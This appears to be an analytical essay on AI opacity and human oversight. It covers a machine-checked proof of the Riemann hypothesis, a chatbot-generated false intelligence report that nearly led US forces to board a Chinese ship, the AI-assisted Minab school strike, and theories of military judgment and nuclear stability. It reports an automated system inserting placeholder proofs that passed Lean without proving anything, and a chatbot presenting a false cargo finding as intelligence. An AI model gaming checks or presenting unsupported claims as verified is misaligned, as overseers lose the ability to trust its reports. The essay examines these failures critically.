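The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It is the conjecture that every point where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers. If it is true, the distribution of the primes always stays close to the average pattern that mathematicians expect.

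On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), Alpöge is still absorbing the "astounding amount of mathematics" it draws on. Claude also wrote a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge found unreadable.

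The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, a large library of mathematics already written in Lean, certified the proof the next day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they describe four tests, each of which rules out a different way of being fooled:

1. *The statement is correct.* Someone could prove a statement that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
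2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people ran Lean on Alpöge's code without errors, and all of them obtained the same file.
3. *The code proves that statement.* Somewhere in 17 million lines, a term could have changed its meaning. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and its Mathlib definitions, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. *The proof is valid.* Several programs checked an exported copy of the proof, which contained no code that could run and interfere with them.

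Only people can do the first test, because no program can check the definition against what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The definition is one line long, but its exclusion of the point *s* = 1 would puzzle a newcomer. The zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one, which the definition excludes.

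In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) published a log of the checks he ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took 28 minutes to go through it and another took just over three. Older versions of two checkers neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they could not handle one construction in it. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the same family of models that helped find the proof. This makes his log weaker evidence on its own, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks using the files and instructions he published.

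The proof checkers could all make the same mistake, as language models often do, because they all apply Lean's logic. If that logic were flawed, they would all accept a false proof. To guard against this, two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, assuming standard set theory. Durán and Jongsma argued that checking one opaque program with another only moves the need for trust elsewhere. Here, people end up trusting programs that are far simpler than Claude and that they can inspect.

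Mathematicians can check each proof separately, so they do not need to know how reliable Claude is. Even if Claude had produced 999 faulty proofs first, this one would be just as certain. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. Players can confirm that move 37 was good only by consulting KataGo, another opaque network, so the evidence for the proof is much better.

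### Results that experts unpacked

Mathematicians already understand some of the other results. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an upper limit. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose models had found arrangements that exceed the limit. Park (2026) recounts in *Automation Without Understanding* that the model used tools algebraic number theorists had developed for quite different purposes. Nine mathematicians published a companion paper the same day as the announcement, so they must have seen the argument earlier. They had verified it, simplified it and put it into terms others in the field could use.

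In October OpenAI announced 377 more results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis says only that the zeros' real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), number theorists had worked through the proof within two weeks. The number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered, which presumably helped them follow it.

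These two results count against Hill and Blair's principle that the more creative a machine's idea is, the less people will understand it at first. Both solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations, yet experts could soon follow them. The Riemann proof fits the principle better, but even it may be hard to follow because it is long and uses a wide range of mathematics, not because it contains an idea people can't understand. Nobody will know which until someone has simplified the proof.

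Experts can also understand a proof before a computer can check it. Park describes a team that asked an automated system to translate the unit-distance result into Lean. Mathlib lacked some of the number theory the proof needed, so the system filled the gaps with placeholders that Lean accepted although they proved nothing. This failure shows why it was not enough for Alpöge's code to compile. A second team succeeded only by assuming the two deepest theorems without proof, a shortcut visible to anyone who reads the final statement.

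### Must a proof convey understanding?

Some mathematicians and philosophers think the Riemann proof lacks what makes a proof valuable. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible, give mathematicians insight, and contain ideas they can share. They also value proofs because a reader can, in principle, check one without relying on anyone else.

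Someone who runs a proof checker does not have to take Alpöge's word for the result, but learns only that it is true. De Toffoli and Duede's objection concerns what mathematicians can do with a proof afterwards, not its accuracy, since they concede that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. As Yates points out, mathematicians can now rely on the many earlier results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis. But until someone understands the argument, they will struggle to adapt its method to a related problem.

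This loss would matter more to a general than to a mathematician, because a theorem stays true but a sound plan can become disastrous within days if the enemy moves. An officer who understood the plan could often see which parts still worked, but one who knew only that it had passed a check would have to repeat the check after every change.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) makes two stronger objections: that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct, and that no human could reasonably claim responsibility for it. A few hours later, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they "hereby certify" both the theorem's statement and its proof. People who can explain what they checked have therefore taken responsibility for the proof's correctness. The Association is right, however,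 that nobody can yet explain the proof's ideas.

### Claims that a machine can check

Park wants governments to extend this kind of checking to other important decisions. When an AI system's reasoning has serious consequences, its developers or users should require it to state in a formal language the claims on which the decision depends, with a proof or certificate that independent programs can check. An auditor would then not have to rely on the system's own account of why it is right.

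Park acknowledges that a valid proof can rest on false premises, serve the wrong objective or answer a badly specified question. Suppose a system advises that a fleet can maintain a blockade for 30 days because it has 6,000 tonnes of fuel and burns 200 tonnes a day. A checker can confirm the division, but if the tanks hold only 3,000 tonnes, the fleet will run out of fuel after 15 days even though the proof is valid.

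The proposal would still help in this example, because a supply officer can measure the fuel once the system has stated the figure. It would help much less with a premise such as "the enemy will back down within three weeks", which neither an officer nor a program can check.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of a false intelligence report. CNN reporters Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They cited four people familiar with the episode, and the Pentagon did not respond to their questions.

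*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

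Commanders treated the report as accurate. Armed personnel got ready to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. According to the CNN text in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials "dug deeper" into the report shortly before the operation and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

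The report's familiar format was much of the problem. Officers who read a conventional intelligence report usually assume that an analyst has compared the sources and judged how far to trust them. AI can now produce a report in the same format when nobody has done that work. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, makes a related point in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). She says that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the sources.

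Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. That may be true of the analyst, who did not notice that the chatbot's answer was false. But it does not explain why the commanders believed the report, because nothing in the report indicated that a machine had written it.

The unknowns include what the ship was carrying and what prompted officials to look again. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgment. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* makes the more cautious prediction that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

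Under Park's proposal, the analyst would have had to set out the steps of the argument, perhaps that the manifest listed a certain item and that only a nuclear weapons programme would need it. A proof checker would have accepted the inference even if one of these claims was false. But an officer could have checked the first claim against the manifest, and an engineer could have assessed the second. The military could get most of this benefit without a formal language by requiring every report to cite a document for each claim and disclose how its author used AI.

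CNN's sources described similar earlier errors and said the services had no common guidelines for catching them. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports officials' complaint that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. An officer who receives a report from another command may therefore not know what checks it has passed.

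### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports these findings and notes that another UN communication cited information that at least 168 people died.

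The school stood on a site that US records still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. Nobody had connected that tool to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the entry, and the imagery they used was reportedly seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry.

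#### What part did AI play?

Press accounts disagree about how much AI contributed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign in March. They said people had probably put the compound on a target list long before the war, and AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

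Bloomberg later reported a larger role for software, according to a summary by EconoTimes. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that the Maven Smart System had recommended the site as a target for the first day. Maven, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, where staff can plan strikes. The sources also said that some staff at US Central Command had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site.

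The two accounts are compatible on the main point. People left a wrong entry in a database, and Maven then recommended a target based on that entry. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, but this is not a finding of the inquiry.

The role of Anthropic's Claude is even less clear. The Decoder reports that it was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a more limited job, scanning and summarising documents. Neither account attributes the choice of the school to Claude.

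It is also unclear whether anyone properly checked the target. US doctrine includes an optional procedure called target vetting, in which staff verify the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody outside the military knows whether Central Command carried it out. Members of Congress asked whether a human had verified the target, according to Military Times. In July they demanded the Pentagon's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), which the Pentagon had still not published in late October.

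#### Would the strike have happened without Maven?

The wrong entry would have been in the database with or without Maven, and planners working by hand might have chosen the same site, though more slowly. Bloomberg found that Maven reduced work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, according to EconoTimes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, although staff had selected many of them in advance. Earlier reviewers had time and still missed the school, so extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a recent picture.

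In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not ensure control over targeting decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab case suggests one reason. A reviewer who checked Maven's recommendation against the official database would have found that they matched, because both contained the same mistake.

More automation might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public maps and pass any discrepancy to a person. Keating reports that Palantir has since changed Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation. These measures can work only if they use a source that does not repeat the original error, because databases copied from one old record provide no more evidence than the record itself.

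### What Petrov knew

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the glare of missile engines.

Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground-based radar had also detected no missiles.

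Some invented figures show how much the number of missiles could matter. Suppose that before the alarm the odds against an attack that night were 10,000 to 1, and that the system would always detect an attack but would also raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm then shortens the odds to 10 to 1 against, which is a 9% chance of nuclear war. But if false alarms are 50 times more likely than real ones to show only five missiles, an alarm showing five lengthens the odds to 500 to 1 against.

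Petrov used his knowledge of American strategy and of the machine's weaknesses, along with evidence from a separate instrument. The satellite system had none of these, but engineers could have built some of them in, for example by having a program compare the number of missiles reported with the number a serious attack would need. His case therefore does not prove that only a human could have recognised the false alarm.

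This kind of reasoning can also go wrong. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft. The officer who took their call knew that a flight of American bombers was due from California, and he told them not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. Like Petrov, the officer used background knowledge to dismiss a warning from a new technology. Petrov later admitted that he had never been certain. People who cite him as a model of human judgment are choosing a case in which the sceptic was right.

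Petrov at least knew that his warning came from a new machine, and he could look for confirmation elsewhere. The commanders who planned to board the Chinese ship did not know that a chatbot had identified its cargo, so they had no particular reason to suspect the kind of mistake chatbots make. In Minab, the evidence that would have justified doubt was in a tool the target planners did not see.

### Bad data, not brilliant strategy

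In the two cases from the Iran war, a chatbot answered a factual question incorrectly, and Maven recommended a building that a database wrongly described. People easily understood both mistakes once they looked in the right place. Wiener, Kissinger, and Hill and Blair feared a different problem, in which machines would succeed by means people could not follow.

Much of the opacity in these cases was what Müller calls shallow, since the institution could have found out what its officers did not know. It could have asked how the analyst wrote the report, or looked for the note from 2019. The chatbot may have been more deeply opaque, but officials did not have to understand its network to discover that it was wrong about the cargo. Better records and independent checks would probably have helped more here than research into how networks work.

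Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected Hamas members, suggests that knowing about a system's errors is not enough either. Keating cites a report in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices early in the Gaza war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. If they knew that figure, they relied on the system despite having a fair idea of how often it would fail.

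Albergotti wrote in March 2026 that language models could not yet suggest strategies or make targeting decisions on their own, though Palantir expected their role to grow. These cases therefore do not refute the older argument, since they cannot show what would happen if a government relied on a machine that was a better strategist than its generals. An army could correct every fault that contributed to Minab and still be unable to judge such a machine's campaign plan.

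The cases do support two parts of the argument: errors in war can be irreversible, as Minab was, and people may discover a mistake only at the last moment or too late. Neither danger requires a superhuman machine. The closest thing to one in these cases is the system that helped Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, and people could check that result completely before relying on it. No public case yet combines superhuman means, a plan nobody can check and an irreversible decision, which is the combination Hill and Blair fear.

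### Cases nobody reports

The Minab case became known because its consequences were terrible, and the Chinese ship case because people told reporters about it. We cannot tell from these cases how often AI misleads a military. Journalists will eventually hear of a dramatic example whether one AI-assisted report in 100 contains a serious error or only one in 100,000 does, if armies produce enough reports. No one has published a comparable rate for analysts working without AI either, so we also cannot tell from the cases whether AI has made intelligence more or less accurate.

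Most successes go unreported because nothing notable happens, as when a chatbot correctly identifies a ship's cargo as harmless and a navy leaves the ship alone. If an analyst notices a chatbot's mistake and deletes the sentence, the error may leave no record. Militaries also keep some averted disasters secret, and the public did not learn of Petrov's false alarm until the 1990s.

Some failures also go unnoticed. Officials discovered the error about the Chinese ship when they examined the report more closely, just before an operation based on it. If a chatbot had wrongly described a ship full of weapons as harmless, nobody would have prepared to board it, and the mistake might never have been discovered. The known cases may therefore make it look as if AI mainly raises false alarms, when it also misses real threats.

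A military could measure this by logging every AI-assisted report and having independent analysts recheck a random sample, including reports that led to no action. If 300 rechecked reports contained no serious errors, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that the rate of serious errors was below 1%. The analysts would need sources that the original author had not relied on, or they might repeat the author's mistake and count the report as correct.

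## Accounts that put human judgment and command at the centre

Bad records and careless reading caused the harm in the Iran war, not a brilliant plan that nobody could understand. Several scholars would expect this. They think the main question about military AI is what people contribute: their values, their feel for a situation and their experience of command. In their accounts, opacity matters less, or for a different reason.

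Suppose an enemy has seized an island, and a cabinet is considering a blockade of the enemy's main port. An AI system recommends the blockade and estimates an 80% chance that the enemy will withdraw, a 17% chance of a long stalemate and a 3% chance of a wider war. Nobody can say how it arrived at these figures.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Goldfarb and the political scientist Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as how the enemy will respond. Judgment is deciding how good or bad each outcome would be. Machine learning has made prediction easier, and they argue that this makes judgment more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), their article in *International Security*, concludes that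 AI will make people more important in war.

The cabinet's problem shows why. Say that ministers score a withdrawal as a gain of 100, a stalemate as a loss of 20, a wider war as a loss of 1,000 and no blockade as 0. The blockade is then worth

0.80 × 100 − 0.17 × 20 − 0.03 × 1,000 = 46.6.

A minister who thinks a wider war would be three times as bad gets −13.4 from the same forecast, so the ministers may agree about every probability and still disagree about sending the fleet.

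On this account, AI works well when an organisation has plenty of reliable data and people can state in advance what they want. Goldfarb and Lindsay combine the two conditions:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do better (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

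They expect military operations to combine poor data with difficult judgment more often than business does. In the strike on the school in Minab, the goal was clear but the data were wrong, which fits the "automation is risky" cell they had described more than five years earlier.

When people can state their judgment in advance, a few senior officials can apply it everywhere, for instance by ordering the fleet to stop every tanker bound for the port. Otherwise they have to leave the judgment to whoever meets the unforeseen case, such as a young captain who sees refugees on a tanker's deck and knows the enemy may have put them there. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents who cannot defeat an army's predictions to attack the judgment behind them, with disinformation, morally fraught targets and attempts to split alliances. They recommend better-educated personnel, including junior officers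 who understand the politics of a conflict and can reconfigure a system when the problem changes.

Opacity plays a small part in this account. Goldfarb and Lindsay think people must audit the machine's predictions, but they do not expect it to devise strategies that nobody can follow. Yet good judgment about values cannot correct a bad forecast. If the true chance of a wider war is 8%, with a stalemate at 12%, the blockade is worth −2.4 even to the ministers who scored it at 46.6. Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that the cabinet should never have taken the forecast from a machine, because there is so little data on how this enemy responds to blockades. That is sound advice, but it is close to the opacity argument, since the reason for it is that nobody has good grounds for trusting the forecast.

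The evidence for these accounts is mostly economic reasoning and military history. Guided weapons, for example, allowed smaller forces to do more but required more complex command. The pattern may not continue, because better prediction increases the need for human judgment only until AI supplies the judgment too. A blockade plan from a language model already contains trade-offs as well as forecasts. Lindsay (2024) argues in *The More Dismal Science* that AI cannot decide what is worth killing and dying for. AI has no authority to decide that, but it can predict what a minister would decide, and a tired minister may accept the prediction.

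### Who chooses the options?

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that machine prediction and human judgment will become harder to tell apart in practice. The OODA loop is the American strategist John Boyd's description of fighting as a cycle in which people observe, orient, decide and act. Boyd thought orientation, which includes a person's culture, experience and expectations, shapes what they observe. If a machine interprets the situation, the person who decides starts from the machine's interpretation.

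Johnson names several pressures that blur the line. People under stress hand their thinking over to machines, agencies distort intelligence for political reasons, and rival states hurry to adopt AI first. Johnson also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a system has power over people's "cognitive intake" if it filters what they see without disclosing what it left out.

The system might discard an option, such as putting the island under a neutral country's control, and leave the cabinet to choose between a blockade, an air strike and doing nothing. Ministers could judge those three perfectly and still miss the best option. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap". It differs from automation bias because the missing options never reach the people who decide.

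*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) compares the commander to a prosecutor who writes the charges after a police officer has chosen which evidence to include. The officer's selection explains the outcome better than the prosecutor's signature. The paper concludes that reasoning over data selected by an AI agent is not human judgment in any substantive sense. This conclusion goes too far, because a prosecutor can ask for the rest of the file. The cabinet could likewise demand a list of discarded options and have a separate staff work from the original reports. Johnson mentions training and war games as ways to keep prediction and judgment separate, but doubts that the separation will last.

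In these accounts, the dangerous kind of opacity is omission. A faithful explanation of why the system preferred a blockade to an air strike might never mention the neutral country. The finished plan may also hide how many choices went into it. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, warns that plausible AI plans can obscure where judgment is required.

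Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a war game at the US Army War College in July 2025. A team asked a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for a plan, and the plan did not account for resource limits. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, but one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." The players could read the plan and find its flaw, so opacity was not the problem. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and one game with an older model cannot show how common such deference is.

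Johnson cites studies in which people deferred to machines more as their work became more stressful, demanding and rushed. But a crisis also raises the stakes, which Horowitz and Kahn noted may make people more cautious.

Johnson thinks limiting AI to tactics would not solve the problem, because tactical decisions have strategic effects. Software that only schedules patrols may determine which merchant ship the fleet stops first, and stopping a Chinese one could widen the war. During the blockade of Cuba in 1962, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, questioned the navy's chief about exactly how its ships would stop a Soviet vessel, because a routine decision at sea could have started a nuclear war.

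### A strategist without a body

Payne's theory of machine strategy would apply even if every system could explain itself. Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that strategy has always been the work of human minds shaped by evolution, bodies and cultures. Nuclear weapons vastly increased the possible destruction, but the people threatening to use them still felt fear and pride. AI is a more radical change because the strategist may be neither "embodied nor encultured". For Payne, the main danger is the difference between how an AI solves a problem and how the people who set it would solve it with the machine's speed and brainpower.

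The gap is hard to close partly because people often do not know what they want, or how badly, until the fighting starts. The cabinet may begin the blockade believing that the island is worth a small risk. If the enemy then sinks a frigate and 200 sailors die, ministers may want revenge, or may want to go home. The system could serve what they wanted at the start, what they want now, or what it predicts they will want later. Each choice could lead to a different plan, and a full explanation of the system's reasoning would not show which choice is right. Wiener worried that people would state their goal badly, and Payne adds that they may not have a settled goal.

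Human psychology also does harm in war. Payne lists groupthink, excessive optimism and poor judgment of risk among the faults a machine might avoid. But he thinks emotion can help too, and points to the confusion and fear American leaders felt as they worked through the Cuban missile crisis. He suggests a lack of fear as one possible reason the models in his 2026 experiment showed no horror at nuclear war.

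Payne has revised part of the theory. In 2021 he wrote in *Minds Make Strategy* that AI made no attempt to understand other minds. His later essay *Will machines make strategy?*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, describes asking a language model whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The model's training data ended in summer 2021, months before the invasion, but it rated an invasion "likely", meaning 60–79% probable, in nine of ten attempts. It also discussed President Putin's secrecy and sensitivity to slights. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because it concerns one event whose outcome Payne already knew, and nine similar answers show only that the model was consistent.

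Still, the revision seems correct, because a machine that feels no pride can learn from books how proud people behave, just as a doctor can predict the course of an illness without having had it. The difference in kind therefore affects what a machine cares about more than what it can forecast. A cabinet with an accurate forecast that the enemy will fight to avoid humiliation must still decide whether to risk being humiliated itself.

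In *Warbots*, a review of Payne's book *I, Warbot*, Salisbury (2021) draws the lesson that armies should use AI for tactics but not strategy. One reason given is that machines cannot truly combine ideas in new ways. That claim is hard to maintain now that an OpenAI model has solved a famous geometry problem with tools from algebraic number theory. Johnson's objection also applies, since the effects of using AI for tactics may not stay tactical. A more practical idea from the book is that a machine should check that it is still doing what its commander wants. The cabinet could apply this by making its order lapse at the first death unless ministers renew it.

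### Intuition that withers

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp the decisive point in a confused situation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear that commanders will lose this ability if they keep deferring to AI, because they develop and maintain it by exercising independent judgment. An admiral who has approved many sensible AI-made plans may no longer sense when one is bad.

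In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, much of *coup d'œil* is prediction rather than judgment, because Clausewitz described it as the rapid discovery of a truth. Prediction is the part of a decision that machines make easier. Someone could therefore agree with them that people must set the goals and still be happy to let the admiral's intuition decline.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry that software can contain political and ethical choices that commanders never see, a kind of hidden reasoning they call "delegated infopolitik". For example, a patrol system might treat any ship with its transponder off as hostile, although no minister approved that rule. Such opacity is usually shallow, because the supplier could look the rule up. Commanders' loss of intuition does not depend on opacity, because even a perfectly explained plan deprives them of practice.

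They want military academies to have officers write out the reasoning behind their decisions, routinely challenge plans and log possible biases. They also want the academies to keep alternatives that work without the software. Wilcox and Metcalf similarly advise planners to think about a problem before asking a machine about it.

There is little evidence that intuition will weaken. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat report that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60–80% of the time even when these are demonstrably wrong. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice far less often, so the rate varies widely. Neither result shows what happens to an officer's skill over years. Defense One (2026) found little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affects its users or taking steps to maintain their skills.

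The best evidence on long-term skill comes from Go players, who improved after superhuman programs appeared. They train with the programs but choose their own moves in tournaments, and they learn the result of every game. An officer who approves AI plans every day may get no such practice or feedback. This difference supports having officers make their own plan before comparing it with the machine's.

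The account also assumes that commanders' intuition was good to begin with. An admiral who has never run a blockade would have as few relevant cases to learn from as the AI does. A war game can provide practice, but the admiral may learn the game's quirks, as a machine would.

### Experts and spies whom leaders could not check

Leaders have long relied on people whose reasoning or sources they could not check. Before the Iraq war, an informant code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. He had invented the claim, and the CIA had not questioned him itself when the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented it to the United Nations in 2003. Leaders have also received advice from computers for decades. Salisbury describes VRYAN, a KGB computer model from 1979 that used data on over 40,000 measures to warn of an American nuclear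 attack.

Ministers could hardly govern if they were never allowed to act on advice they cannot understand. But they usually have safeguards when they act on such advice, and some of these would work better with AI than others.

*Grading sources* should carry over well for factual claims. Many intelligence services give a report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for how well other evidence supports it. An honest grade would have warned the officers who read the report on the Chinese ship. Grading helps less with forecasts. The Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* argues that checks such as the origin and quality of data help least when a system generates plans and predictions. The cabinet could grade the claim that most of the enemy's fuel passes through the port, but not the estimate of a 3% chance of a wider war.

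The use of *rival advisers* carries over less well to AI. In 1962, Robert Kennedy told his brother, the president, that a surprise attack on Cuba would be another Pearl Harbor, while the air force chief, Curtis LeMay, argued that anything less would be like appeasing Hitler at Munich. The president knew both men and could allow for their leanings. Rival language models often share errors, and their leanings are harder to allow for because they change with the subject and wording. A minister would probably learn more by comparing a human staff's advice with one model's than by consulting three models.

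Gradual promotion is another safeguard. An admiral usually reaches high command after decades of smaller commands, watched by people who can stop the next promotion. A navy could promote an AI system from scheduling fuel to planning patrols, but it would have to start again, at least in part, whenever the supplier replaced the model.

*Personal responsibility* applies only to the people around an AI system. It reduces what *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) calls accountability risk, the risk that nobody can give a defensible account of the decision. It does less to reduce the separate risk of acting on poorly supported claims, since officials can formally approve a false claim, as the Curveball case shows.

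The comparison therefore supports some uses of opaque AI, mainly for factual claims that someone can confirm. It gives less support for relying on the blockade forecast. Human forecasts of war are often bad too, but ministers have more experience of how human advisers go wrong.

### Where the accounts disagree about the port

Suppose engineers could give the cabinet a faithful explanation of the 3% figure. The system predicts no wider war because the enemy's captains have orders not to fire first and its air force has fuel for only four days. Officers confirm both facts. This would answer most of the objection to the blockade based on opacity, but the objections from the other accounts would remain. Goldfarb and Lindsay would want ministers to decide how bad a wider war would be. Johnson would ask which options the system had discarded, and Payne would ask whether ministers would still want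 the island after losing a frigate. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat might worry more, since a clear explanation gives the admiral even less reason to plan independently.

Suppose the figure stays unexplained but people do everything these accounts recommend. Ministers agree on their values, examine the discarded options and promise to meet again after the first death. The admiral plans a blockade before seeing the machine's version. If the true chance of a wider war is 8%, the blockade is still a mistake by the ministers' own standards. The admiral might put the risk at 10%, but even with better human judgment, the cabinet would have to decide whether to believe the admiral's estimate or the machine's without knowing why the machine's was different.

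The opacity argument and Payne's theory are both reasons to start with a step the cabinet can withdraw, such as inspecting ships without turning any back. The enemy's response would test the forecast, and ministers might find out how much they care about the island. Goldfarb and Lindsay's point about adversaries is a reason for caution even here, because an enemy who knows the cabinet is watching for a reaction may stay calm through a week of inspections to draw the fleet closer.

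## Accounts that put speed, deterrence, rivalry or loss of control at the centre

AI could make war more likely even if every commander had a faithful explanation of every recommendation it made. Some students of nuclear strategy worry about how AI affects the balance between rival states, whether or not anyone understands it. Others fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals, and still others doubt that governments will delegate enough to AI for such fears to come true.

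### Finding the other side's missiles

Nuclear powers deter one another mainly by being able to retaliate. If a state's missiles would survive a surprise attack, its enemy gains nothing by striking first, and its leaders can safely wait when a radar shows something odd. *Strategic stability* is the condition in which neither side feels pressure to strike first. Russia and China rely partly on truck-mounted missiles, which are hard to hit because they keep moving.

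In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, held three workshops for specialists in AI and nuclear security. The resulting paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), reports the worry that AI could combine data from many sensors well enough to track trucks that carry nuclear missiles. An attacker would still have to hit a truck that keeps moving while the weapon is in flight. At 30 km/h, the truck could be anywhere within 5 km after ten minutes (an area of about 79 square kilometres), but only within 1 km after two minutes (about 3 square kilometres). RAND's model suggests that an attacker would need three of the large warheads on American submarine missiles to cover one truck after a ten-minute flight, while one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would be enough. From close enough, even conventional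 weapons might work, and a threat to use those is much easier to believe.

The tracking system can do harm even if it doesn't work, because a government that thinks it is about to lose its missiles may build more of them or fire them while it still can. Geist and Lohn think a nearly effective capability might be more dangerous than one that works.

Making the tracking software explainable would not remove this danger and might increase it. If American engineers could show that their system finds 95% of Russia's launchers, Russian generals would have more reason to fear it. Evidence that it finds only 20% would reassure them, but the United States would be reluctant to reveal how to hide launchers from the system. Geist and Lohn therefore suggest agreements on things inspectors can see, such as a ban on basing suitable weapons within a certain distance of the launchers.

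The machine's weaknesses could even be stabilising. Some AI researchers at the workshops argued that trained networks are inherently easy to fool, so a state that can disguise its launchers may stop worrying that they will be found. But an attacker might also strike because it believes it can fool the other side's early-warning system.

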